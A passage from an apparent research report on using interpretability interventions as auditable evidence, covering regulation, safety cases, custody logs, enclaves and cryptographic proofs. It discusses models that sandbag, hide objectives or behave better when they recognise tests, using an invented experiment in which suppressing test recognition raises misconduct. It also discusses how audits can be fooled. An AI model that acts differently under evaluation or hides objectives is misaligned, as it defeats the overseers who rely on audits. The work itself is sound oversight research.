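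The Act comes closer to addressing interpretability in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that the article doesn't specify how faithful an interpretation must be or how to check it. On a permissive reading, a developer could comply by providing a coloured map meant to show which words most influenced an answer, even if the map poorly reflected what the network computed.

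Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply with Article 55. The Code calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues say this can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and they match these standards to their levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. They also cite an appendix on drawing out a model's full abilities, which they read as allowing, but not requiring, developers to provide activations to reduce the risk of undetected sandbagging. None of the provisions they discuss calls for an intervention as evidence. The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, roughly four times what Apollo had for Sonnet 4.5.

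The Code defines these standards by current practice, so they can rise without any change to the text. If embedded assessors started running interventions routinely, a developer that refused to allow them would find it harder to claim that its own arrangements are state of the art.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies on disclosure. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent to which they involved third-party evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law does not name interventions either. A developer may describe an intervention in its published summary, as Anthropic has done in system cards, but the law does not entitle an auditor to run one.

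### Twenty-one instruments compared

Seth and Sankarapu extended the question to 21 governance instruments, a mixture of laws, guidelines, one vetoed bill and developers' voluntary frameworks. For each instrument they compared two levels of access on a five-step scale:

behavioural < documents < grey-box < white-box < state-embedded

Each instrument's rating compares two levels of access. *A* is the level that the instrument's accepted evidence implicitly assumes, and *V* is the highest level that independent evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. An instrument was coded green if *V* was at least as high as *A*, amber if *V* was lower but controlled access could close the gap, and red if closing the gap would take access that evaluators do not have at scale.

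In the resulting table, sixteen instruments are amber and three are red. Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, is part green and part amber, and one UN resolution has no colour. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that no instrument aligns fully with what independent evaluators can check.

The colours deserve some caution because they reflect more than the evidence each law accepts. Article 55 is amber and SB 53 is red, though both have the same entry for access (behavioural tests plus documents). The colours differ because Seth and Sankarapu take SB 53 to imply that a developer can show its model has no hidden objectives. The statute requires only that developers publish their assessments, which is a weaker demand. Seth and Sankarapu also say mistakenly that SB 53 has no civil penalties, when the state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

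They acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal texts, and that deciding what evaluators can be expected to obtain involves a value judgement. They also note that their rule excludes one-off arrangements, so the embedded assessments of late 2026 would not change the colours until such access became routine.

The access column is more informative here because it depends less on these judgements. Only one of the 21 instruments assumes white-box evidence, the California bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

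### Are behavioural tests enough?

Behavioural tests are sufficient evidence for many claims. Seth and Sankarapu agree that they can establish whether a model has a particular ability, how biased its answers are, or how well it copes with specified kinds of input. If a model writes working attack code during a test, an auditor gains little from locating the responsible layer. AI Verify does well in their comparison because most of its claims are of this kind.

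The dispute is over claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. Supporters of behavioural testing argue that regulators of aircraft and medical devices also work with probabilities, and that a safety case built on good tests can bound the risk well enough to act on. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft and devices fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions they face. Language models have no comparable limits and, unlike aircraft, may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

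That last difference is important, but developers can also get behavioural evidence from logs of real use, in which the model has less reason to suspect an evaluation. One of the claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A million logged tasks with almost no misconduct would be strong evidence about ordinary tasks, and an auditor might prefer it to any experiment with *v*. It would be weaker evidence about a rare situation that the logs did not contain, and it would depend on monitors that could recognise misconduct.

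Many regulators also require a documented process because nobody can verify the outcome directly. Seth and Sankarapu accept that the gap they identify may be partly deliberate for this reason. They still want laws to state how little a documented process can prove about hidden objectives, and they propose a pilot that would add internal evidence to existing audits.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

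The test of whether audit evidence is sufficient and appropriate comes from financial auditing, where International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500) sets it out. The standard does not bind AI auditors, but its vocabulary is useful to them. Under ISA 500, the auditor needs more evidence where the risk of error is greater. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from an independent source or the auditor obtains it directly. An auditor who relies on information from the audited company has to consider whether it is accurate and complete.

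By this test, an auditor's own run of the suppression experiment is better evidence than a developer's account of it. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 results would count as company information, which an auditor could use after checking it. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction between AAL-1, where auditors take most company statements at face value, and AAL-2, where they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves.

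ISA 500 also states that more evidence may not make up for its poor quality. If *v* carries something besides test recognition, running 5,000 scenarios instead of 500 would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. The money would be better spent on a second vector that the auditor finds by a different method.

### The experiment inside a safety case

Safety engineers often write a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be true or false. Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning from evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim they support. Apollo's work at OpenAI has a similar structure. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that reasoning behind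 it would be detectable.

The invented experiment bears on the second of these. A test is strong only if the model's conduct in the test is a fair guide to its conduct elsewhere. Suppose the developer's safety case contains this fragment, with an invented limit of 5%:

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | In ordinary use, the model takes fewer than 5% of its opportunities for misconduct | Follows if both claims below are true |
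| Claim 1 | In tests, it takes well under 5% of them | 10 of 500 scenarios, unmodified model |
| Claim 2 | It behaves about as well in ordinary use as in tests | 45 of 500 scenarios, with *v* suppressed |

Claim 1 is in good shape. Allowing for chance, 10 cases in 500 suggest a true rate between roughly 1% and 4%. The 45 cases suggest a rate between roughly 7% and 12% for the modified model, which is above the limit. But the main claim concerns the unmodified model in ordinary use, and the auditor has observed neither that model in that setting nor the modified model anywhere but in tests. To get from the 45 cases to a conclusion about ordinary use, the auditor needs four further premises:

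1. The model uses *v* to recognise tests.
2. Subtracting α*v* removes most of that recognition.
3. The subtraction does not increase misconduct in some other way.
4. Apart from being recognisable as tests, the scenarios resemble ordinary use.

The specification documents exactly what the auditor subtracted, so a reviewer can examine the second and third premises without guessing at the method. It does not establish any of the four premises. The third matters most here because misconduct rose, and a general disturbance of the model could have caused the rise. If the auditor had found 10 cases again, the developer would have wanted to cite the experiment in support of Claim 2. The second premise would then have mattered most, because a subtraction too weak to have any effect would also have produced 10 cases.

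How much this uncertainty matters depends on who has to prove what. In a safety case, the developer has to justify Claim 2. A reviewer who thinks a general disturbance is quite possible could still decide that the 45 cases leave the claim unsupported, and withhold approval until the developer explains them. But an auditor who wanted to report that the model misbehaves in 9% of real opportunities would have to defend all four premises.

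## How can a third party check that the recorded intervention was run?

All four premises assume that the software subtracted α*v* from the right model in the 500 scenarios. A reviewer who was not present has only a specification, a count of 45 and the auditor's word. Police examiners have a similar problem when they present files from a suspect's laptop, and they have well-established procedures for it.

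### Chain of custody for digital evidence

A chain of custody is a record of who held an item of evidence, what they did to it and how they kept it unaltered. The main international guidance for digital evidence is ISO/IEC 27037, from 2012. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice in its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006).

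Investigators first identify the devices that may hold relevant data. They then copy the whole disk, usually through a write blocker, which lets a computer read the disk but not change it. Even starting a laptop would alter some of its files. They confirm that the copy is identical to the original and store the original securely. NIST advises examiners to analyse only the copy, so that a mistake doesn't damage the original and an expert for the other side can start from the same material.

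A handling log accompanies the evidence throughout. Under ISO/IEC 27037, it should identify the item, everyone who had access to it, when and where they had it, and why they took it out of storage. If someone could not avoid changing the evidence, the log should name that person and justify the change. Each step has a reasonably close equivalent for a model:

| Step | Suspect's laptop | Audited model |
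|---|---|---|
| Identification | Find the devices that may hold relevant data | List the weights, tokenizer, vector, prompts and software |
| Acquisition | Copy the disk and verify the copy | Copy or freeze the files and hash each one |
| Preservation | Lock the original away | Keep the files read-only, and lodge the hashes with an outsider |
| Handling log | Record who had the disk, when and why | Record who ran what on which files, including failed runs |
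| Examination | Analyse a verified copy | Apply the specification to a verified copy |

The list includes the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because a different one could turn the same prompt into different inputs. In the auditor's experiment, subtracting α*v* changes activations but not the weights file, so the auditor should get the same code when hashing the file before and after the run. An experiment that edited the weights would create a new file, which would need its own hash.

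### Hashes, signatures and logs

SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code called a hash. Changing one letter changes the whole hash unpredictably. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who later receives a copy of the weights can check it by hashing it and comparing the result with the auditor's 7c1e…04. At one gigabyte a second, hashing 400 gigabytes of weights takes about seven minutes.

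If the auditor publishes a hash in place of a confidential specification, someone who knows every field except α could find α by hashing a version of the file with each plausible value and checking which hash matches. The auditor can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

Because a hash does not identify who computed it, the auditor lists all the hashes in one file, called a manifest, and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly this manifest. The auditor can then deposit the signed manifest in a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but makes changes to old ones detectable. The deposit shows that the manifest existed by the date it was logged.

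Software publishers already do much of this. NNsight 0.8.4 has a signed attestation on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages. The signature comes from GitHub Actions, an automated build service. PyPI verified in November 2026 that the file with the stated checksum came from the listed publisher, and the attestation has an entry in a transparency log. The release has 25 files, each with its own hash, because there are separate builds for different Python versions and operating systems. An auditor who writes only "NNsight 0.8.4" has not identified which file ran, but the hash of the installed file would identify it. However, a release with the attention-mask bug described earlier could also have a valid signature.

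Research papers can use the same method for their results. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes with a manifest that indexes every number in the paper with a content hash, its origin and the figure or table it supports. A script checks that the copies used for plotting match the originals. Another file fixes the model names, layers and random seeds, and a public deposit holds the underlying data, listed by SHA-256 hash. An auditor could adopt this layout almost unchanged, adding a hash of the weights next to each model's name.

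Hashing would not have caught an error in an earlier paper by Reblitz-Richardson. The paper reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones, but the ratio fell to about 2 after a correction for the scale of the activations. The error was found only by rereading the paper after publication.

Auditors could use PROV, an existing web standard, for the handling log. It describes entities (such as a dataset), activities (such as a run) and agents (whoever was responsible), which is roughly what a custody log contains. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) used a library that writes such logs automatically. Their log of a small experiment, which fitted a straight line to data, contained the data, the cleaning steps, the start and end times and the Python version. They followed the log and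 got the same line in Microsoft Excel. If each entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, nobody can delete a failed run unnoticed, because every later hash would change.

None of this stops a dishonest party from inventing a run, writing a log of it, and hashing and signing the log. To rule that out, someone has to repeat the computation, or the computation has to produce evidence of itself as it runs.

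### Why the same specification can give different outputs

Repeating the computation isn't simple, because the same inputs often give different outputs, even when the software makes no random choices. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1000.4 down to 1000 twice and ends with 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000.8 and rounds up to 1001.

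A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many units and then combines their partial sums. How it does this can depend on the type of GPU, the routine that performs the calculation, and how many prompts the model is processing together. A scenario processed alone may therefore give slightly different activations from the same scenario in a batch of 50. Lower precision makes the differences larger, and BF16, the 16-bit format that many models use, keeps fewer than three significant decimal digits.

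These differences are usually tiny, but they can change an answer when two candidates for the next token are nearly tied. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives this as a reason why floating-point results are hard to prove exactly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a 235-billion-parameter model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then a few gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York".

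Engineers can remove much of this variation. Horace He's team rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers matched, though generation was slower. Matching results across different types of GPU is harder. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* achieved this for training on three types of NVIDIA GPU, by computing in higher precision and sharing some rounding decisions between machines. The larger of its two models, a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, is very small by current standards.

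### Rerunning the experiment

A second auditor with a copy of the model could check the first auditor's experiment in three steps:

1. Hash the weights, tokenizer, vector, prompts and software, and compare the codes with the manifest.
2. Feed the recorded prompts and answers back through the model with the subtraction switched on, and compare the activations with those from the original run.
3. Generate new answers to the 500 scenarios and count the cases of misconduct.

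In step 2, the second auditor supplies the recorded tokens instead of letting the model choose new ones, so the text can't diverge. Storing all the original activations would take a lot of space, but a compact fingerprint of them is enough. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint that stays nearly the same under small rounding differences. In the conference version's tests (*TOPLOC*), it detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms, on several types of GPU. It needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a million tokens (500 answers of 2,000 tokens each) would take about 8 megabytes. Subtracting α*v* would probably alter the activations at least as much as a change of precision does. If so, the fingerprints would also show whether the intervention was run.

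ISO/IEC 27037 distinguishes repeatability, getting the same result with the same tools and conditions, from reproducibility, getting the same result with the same method but different tools or conditions. A disk copy passes both tests exactly. A model run can be exactly repeatable if the auditor uses the same hardware and the kind of routines that He's team wrote, but a second auditor using different hardware should expect only an approximate match. The inputs to the run (the hashes, settings and prompt tokens) should therefore match exactly, while the outputs should match within a tolerance that the first auditor has stated in advance.

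Results from real audit software give some idea of the necessary tolerance. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran one compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in three hardware setups, using the same kinds of benchmark with 500 prompts each. Accuracy on a general knowledge test was 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, and the rate of toxic answers was 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute these differences to random sampling of words.

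In the invented audit, if every scenario had the same 9% chance of misconduct, the counts from two sound runs would differ by no more than about 18 cases 95% of the time. This is a rough upper limit, because the counts would vary much less if the same scenarios led to misconduct in almost every run. The first auditor could measure the actual variation by running the experiment five times and publishing all five counts. Even a limit of 18 would expose the batching fault described earlier, which cut the count by 34, from 45 to 11.

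Rerunning the intervention is the simplest check and needs no special hardware, so it is the natural choice for open-weight models, which anyone can download. For closed models, an auditor who sends the specification to the developer's computers has to trust the developer to run it on the right model.

### Running the experiment in a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that keeps data sealed, even from the computer's owner. It can also attest to the software it is running, a process that *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) breaks into three parts. First, the system hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the processor signs a report of the hashes with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Second, reproducible builds let anyone compile the published source code and obtain an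 identical file, so a hash in the report corresponds to code people can read. Third, each party compares the signed hashes with the expected ones before sending any data. The report also includes a random number from the party checking it, so the operator can't reuse an old report.

Schnabl and colleagues built an audit procedure on this foundation:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a report covering both.
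2. The developer and the auditor check the report. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted audit code and test data.
3. The enclave hashes everything it has received and runs the audit code in a sandbox, which stops that code from interfering with the rest of the system.
4. The enclave publishes the result with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, code and data.

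For the invented audit, the code would include the subtraction at layer 20, the data would include *v* and the 500 scenarios, and the results would be the counts of 10 and 45. The program that grades the answers would also have to run inside the enclave, or the statement would cover only the answers. Schnabl and colleagues ran ordinary benchmarks without changing any activations, but their procedure does not depend on what the audit code does to the model.

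The prototype was slow because it used an enclave without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. At that rate, a million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58. That is cheap for an audit, but the model was small and had to be compressed to fit.

GPUs with their own enclave support have since removed most of this penalty. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs with the protection on and off, and found a slowdown of about 1.5%. They work for a confidential computing company, but a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), also reports near-zero overhead for a 70-billion-parameter model. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, not whether the protection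 holds against an attacker.

The overhead for an intervention would probably be more than 1.5%. The fastest serving software submits operations to the GPU in large bundles, but software that pauses at chosen layers often has to submit them one at a time. With the protection on, each submission takes about 12 microseconds longer. When Asad and Grunseid ran a 9-billion-parameter model in this step-by-step mode, its speed fell from 246 tokens a second to 127. At those speeds, a million tokens would take a little over two hours instead of one, which an auditor could easily accept. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that uses PyTorch to run models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in a GPU enclave. There is no obvious technical obstacle to using NNsight there.

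Trask and colleagues tested a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. In one test, the benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied the prompts, and AVERI, an auditing institute, graded the answers. In another, Singapore's AI safety institute supplied the prompts. The enclave was meant to keep the prompts secret from Google and the weights secret from the evaluators. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

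The pilot still required considerable trust. The evaluators could not inspect some of the code that ran the model, because it was proprietary and removing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders could not exactly rebuild the operating system image, because building it requires private signing keys. Google, the developer under test, also ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. An auditor could reasonably accept these terms for a first pilot, but a regulator that suspected the developer of cheating should not.

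Trask and colleagues propose that when code has to stay secret, either side may hide parts of it if the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. NNsight's older graph format would fit this arrangement well, since it described an intervention with a known set of operations. The approved list protects the data but does not show that the hidden operations carry out the right experiment. To check that, the reviewer has to be able to see the auditor's own subtraction.

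Even a perfect setup depends on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues mention several published attacks on enclaves and suggest repeating an audit on hardware from different makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. Repeating the audit makes a false result harder to produce but gives an attacker more places to steal the weights from.

### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here, the statement is that a particular model produced a particular output. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. The developer then expresses the model's calculation as a long list of equations, runs the model, and generates a proof that the values at every step satisfy the equations. The auditor can check the proof against the commitment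 without seeing the weights or having to trust a hardware maker.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) applied the idea to auditing with a system called ZkAudit. A developer published hashes of its training data and weights and proved that it had trained the model honestly on that data. An auditor could then request any calculation on the data and weights and receive the answer with a proof that the developer had used the same weights. ZkAudit revealed the model's architecture and could not detect harmful examples planted in the data.

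Speed was the main obstacle to proving runs of large models. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) still described the computational overhead of existing proof systems as prohibitive. By November, two groups had proved runs of much larger models. The table compares these measurements with those for enclaves.

| Method | Model | Measured cost | Measured or described by |
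|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave without GPU | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | 2.2 times the price of the same run outside it | Schnabl and colleagues |
| GPU enclave, bundled operations | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | About 1.5% slower | Asad and Grunseid |
| GPU enclave, step by step | Qwen3.5-9B | 1.94 times slower | Asad and Grunseid |
| Proof with zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | Anchuri and colleagues |
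| Proof with Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
| Proof with FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401B | About 111 tokens a second, in windows of 1,024 | Solberg |

Proving a run with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If each scenario and its answer fit within that length, proving all 1,000 runs of the invented audit (500 with the subtraction and 500 without) would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost $64. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to rule out proofs for a small audit.

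However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so the present version suits open models. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Each of its proofs checks only one token by default, and it does not verify random sampling, which the invented audit uses.

Because floating-point results vary, both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and always gives the same result, and the proof covers that version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the BF16 model at 86.3% of positions. An auditor would have to confirm that *v* and α have the same effect in the whole-number version, or the proof would concern a slightly different experiment. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead accepts ordinary floating-point runs within measured tolerances. It produced no false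 rejections in tests on five models, but one proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds.

As built, Sable would reject the auditor's run, because the committed model contains no subtraction at layer 20. The developers would have to add the subtraction to the equations, which should take little extra computation because it is simple arithmetic. The change might be even easier in systems that prove each layer separately, as *NanoZK* (2026) does for small networks, because only the step after layer 20 would be new.

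Checking a sample takes less computation. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the developer commits to every activation in a run, and the verifier then asks to see a few at random. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and verification about 12. A developer who altered only a few values might escape detection. Leaving out the subtraction would be harder to hide, because *v* normally changes most of the numbers in the residual stream.

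*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) sensibly recommends full proofs for occasional audits whose evidence others may want to recheck later, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware. For a large closed model today, an enclave is more practical because it can run the original model with an ordinary intervention script.

### Is the audited model the deployed one?

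As in digital forensics, an examiner can work on an exact copy of a model's weights without altering the original. But forensic investigators normally seize the laptop or copy its disk themselves, while in an audit the developer usually keeps the original and decides which files to hand over. Even a flawless chain of custody from the first hash onwards can therefore begin with the wrong file.

Providers can have commercial reasons to run something other than the recorded intervention. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a provider may save money by serving a smaller model than it advertises. Song adds that customers can't verify the numerical precision, the hidden instructions that precede their prompt, or how much reasoning the model is allowed. Any of these could change the result of the auditor's experiment without changing the published hash of the weights. A seized disk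 stays as it was, but a developer may replace a model a week after the audit.

In Schnabl and colleagues' partial solution, customers also use the model through an enclave. The enclave looks up the audit's signed statement and loads the weights only if their hash matches the one in the statement. Each reply then comes with evidence linking it to the audited model and the audit result. They suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use this evidence to show that the car was running the model that passed the audit.

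Their design also covers the case where a developer audits a compressed version of its model and deploys the full one. The enclave compresses the model itself and attests that the compressed file came from the full one. This does not show that the two models behave the same way. On the general knowledge test, the compressed Llama scored 51.4% in the enclave and the 16-bit version scored 58.9% on a GPU, although a difference in context size accounts for part of the gap. An auditor should therefore repeat at least some of the 500 scenarios on the full model.

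Most customers do not reach models through such a system. An auditor could still ask the developer for activation fingerprints from a random sample of real requests and compare them with fingerprints from the audited copy. The sample needs to be random because a developer that knew which requests the auditor would check could send only those to the audited model. Without fingerprints or an enclave, the auditor has only the developer's word that hash 7c1e…04 corresponds to the model customers use. A regulator could at least require the developer to sign a statement that it does, so that someone is answerable if the statement is false.

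## What can a correctly run intervention fail to show?

The audit's result could mean less than it seems to even if every hash in the auditor's manifest matches, a second auditor reruns the 500 scenarios and also finds about 45 cases of misconduct, and the developer deploys the model they both tested. Careful researchers have run the intervention they intended and still misinterpreted the result.

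### The metric can decide the verdict

A patching score is a metric's value after patching minus its value before, so it depends on the metric as much as on the patch. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined audit of a medical study. Clinicians use a model to decide whether a short description of a patient suggests a heart attack. The study's researchers patch the model's components and conclude that certain ones do the reasoning behind the label "urgent". The auditors fix the model version, tokenizer, seeds and hardware, confirm that the altered prompts read naturally, and reproduce the main plots with fresh seeds. They then notice that the study measured only the probability of "urgent". When they instead measure the gap between "urgent" and a non-urgent alternative, several of the supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one, so they reject the study's central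 claim.

A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. It converts these scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose, for example, that there are three possible outputs and patching a component lowers only the logit for "other", from 4 to 2.

| Output | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
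|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | 4% | 1 | 16% |
| Non-urgent | 2 | 11% | 2 | 42% |
| Other | 4 | 84% | 2 | 42% |

The probability of "urgent" nearly quadruples, so by that metric the component looks important. But the logit for "urgent" minus the logit for "non-urgent" is −1 both before and after patching, so the component scores zero on logit difference. "Non-urgent" is still about 2.7 times as likely as "urgent". A hospital that wants to know whether the component helps to tell urgent patients from the rest needs the logit difference. Someone investigating why the model gives irrelevant answers might reasonably choose the probability of "urgent".

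### What would a random vector have done?

The metric in the invented audit counts scenarios in which the model's conduct crosses a line. Reblitz-Richardson found a problem with a similar count. In an early experiment, steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction associated with harmfulness flipped 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal, which suggested that the direction mattered. The follow-up compared that direction with 20 random ones of the same length, and this time the harmfulness direction flipped no replies. At the 95th percentile, the random directions flipped 61% of the replies on which the model had been nearly undecided, and 83% at double the strength.

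The harmfulness direction moved every reply the same way, further from the line between refusing and complying. The random directions weakened the model's preferences in general, so replies near the line flipped across it. The number of flips therefore mostly measured how much an intervention disturbed the model.

The auditor can run the same control by subtracting random vectors of the same length as α*v*. Suppose these raise misconduct from 2% to 7% on average. Subtracting α*v* raised it from 2% to 9%, so only 2 of the 7 added percentage points are specific to the chosen direction. The other 5 are the average effect of any subtraction of that size on this model. A gap at least as large as the one between 45 cases (9%) and 35 (7%) would also occur by chance about one time in four. The original difference between 45 cases and 10 is still very unlikely to be due to chance, but it shows only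 that the subtraction changed the misconduct rate.

This control needs more than one random vector, because their effects differ. If *v* were no different from a random vector, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of having a larger effect than all 20 random vectors in a comparison. The auditor also has to decide how to draw the random vectors. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a vector chosen without regard to this may mostly change them in directions where they normally vary little. Reblitz-Richardson therefore drew random directions that matched the natural spread of the activations.

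A comparison with random directions can fail too. In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension accounted for 59% of the variation, so nearly all the random directions lined up with it. The 95th percentile for their overlap with a set of moral directions was 0.92, where 1 is complete overlap, so hardly any chosen direction could have stood out. Rescaling each dimension to the same spread helps, though in some cases two reasonable corrections gave opposite answers.

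An auditor also needs a positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Reblitz-Richardson applied the overlap measure at the position just before the model replies. Known moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 0.557 that random directions reached. A low score for any other direction at that position would have been uninformative, because the measure failed to detect directions known to be there. The activations at that position vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, compared with 40 or more where the model reads the request.

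The auditor could create a positive control for the suppression experiment by training a copy of the model to misbehave unless it sees signs of a test. Suppressing test recognition in that copy should make it misbehave more often. If it doesn't, the method is unlikely to detect the effect in the real model either.

Reblitz-Richardson's evidence comes from one research programme and four models, and each fault was established in only one or two of those models. The paper covers only faults that someone noticed, so we can't tell from it how common they are.

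### Other components can compensate

Ablation has a different weakness, which researchers first noticed in the name-completion task about John and Mary. When they removed the attention heads that normally supplied the name, other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same thing for whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have trained the rest to compensate.

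Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after ablating individual heads on ordinary text. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Removing the head should lower the logit by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2 because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3. An auditor who judged the head by the ablation alone would underestimate its direct contribution by more than half.

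They found such repair in several model families, mainly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot between tokens. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a routine step that rescales the residual stream. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains. The researchers checked for this amplification on the tokens where one head in a small model mattered most. It occurred on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. The amount of repair therefore depends partly on the type of ablation.

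Compensation by other parts of the model makes false reassurance more likely. If the auditor ablates a component and misconduct stays at 2%, the component may still contribute to good conduct in the intact model. Later layers could also compensate for the subtraction at layer 20 if they can detect the test again from other information in the residual stream.

### A direction can work for the wrong reason

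A chosen direction can outperform every random vector and still mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how with a thought experiment about grammar. A language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Whether the subject is male or female correctly has no effect on the verb. Adding one neuron that registers the subject's gender but has no connection to anything later in the network would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

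A researcher then picks a direction halfway between this idle neuron and the direction the model uses for singular and plural. They run "The man next to the counter", but replace the value along the halfway direction with the value from "The woman next to the counter". The verb changes from "is" to "are". The researcher's choice of direction created this link between gender and verb, though the experiment seems to prove that the model itself chooses verbs by gender.

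Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a direction a parasite feature. They also found examples in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using a standard search method that allows only linear combinations of activations.

The auditor's *v* could be of this kind. It might combine a trace of test recognition with a direction that promotes good conduct, like the mixed vector that Anthropic worried about in its Sonnet 4.5 experiments. Subtracting *v* would then raise misconduct, as the auditor observed, even if later layers did not use the test-recognition part. Comparing *v* with random vectors would not reveal the problem, because *v* does affect conduct in a way that random vectors do not.

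Researchers had a similar dispute over an earlier "interpretability illusion", in which patching seemed to work by activating a normally dormant pathway. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts one defence of the method, that an explanation is useful if it lets people predict and control the model. That is a good answer for an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour. But the auditor's claim is about why the unmodified model behaves well, so it matters which pathway the intervention used.

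### Several explanations can fit the same data

Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, meaning every subset of its parts that might compute XOR on its own. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. Each circuit had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

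In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, up to about four tasks. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ. They also say, reasonably, that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

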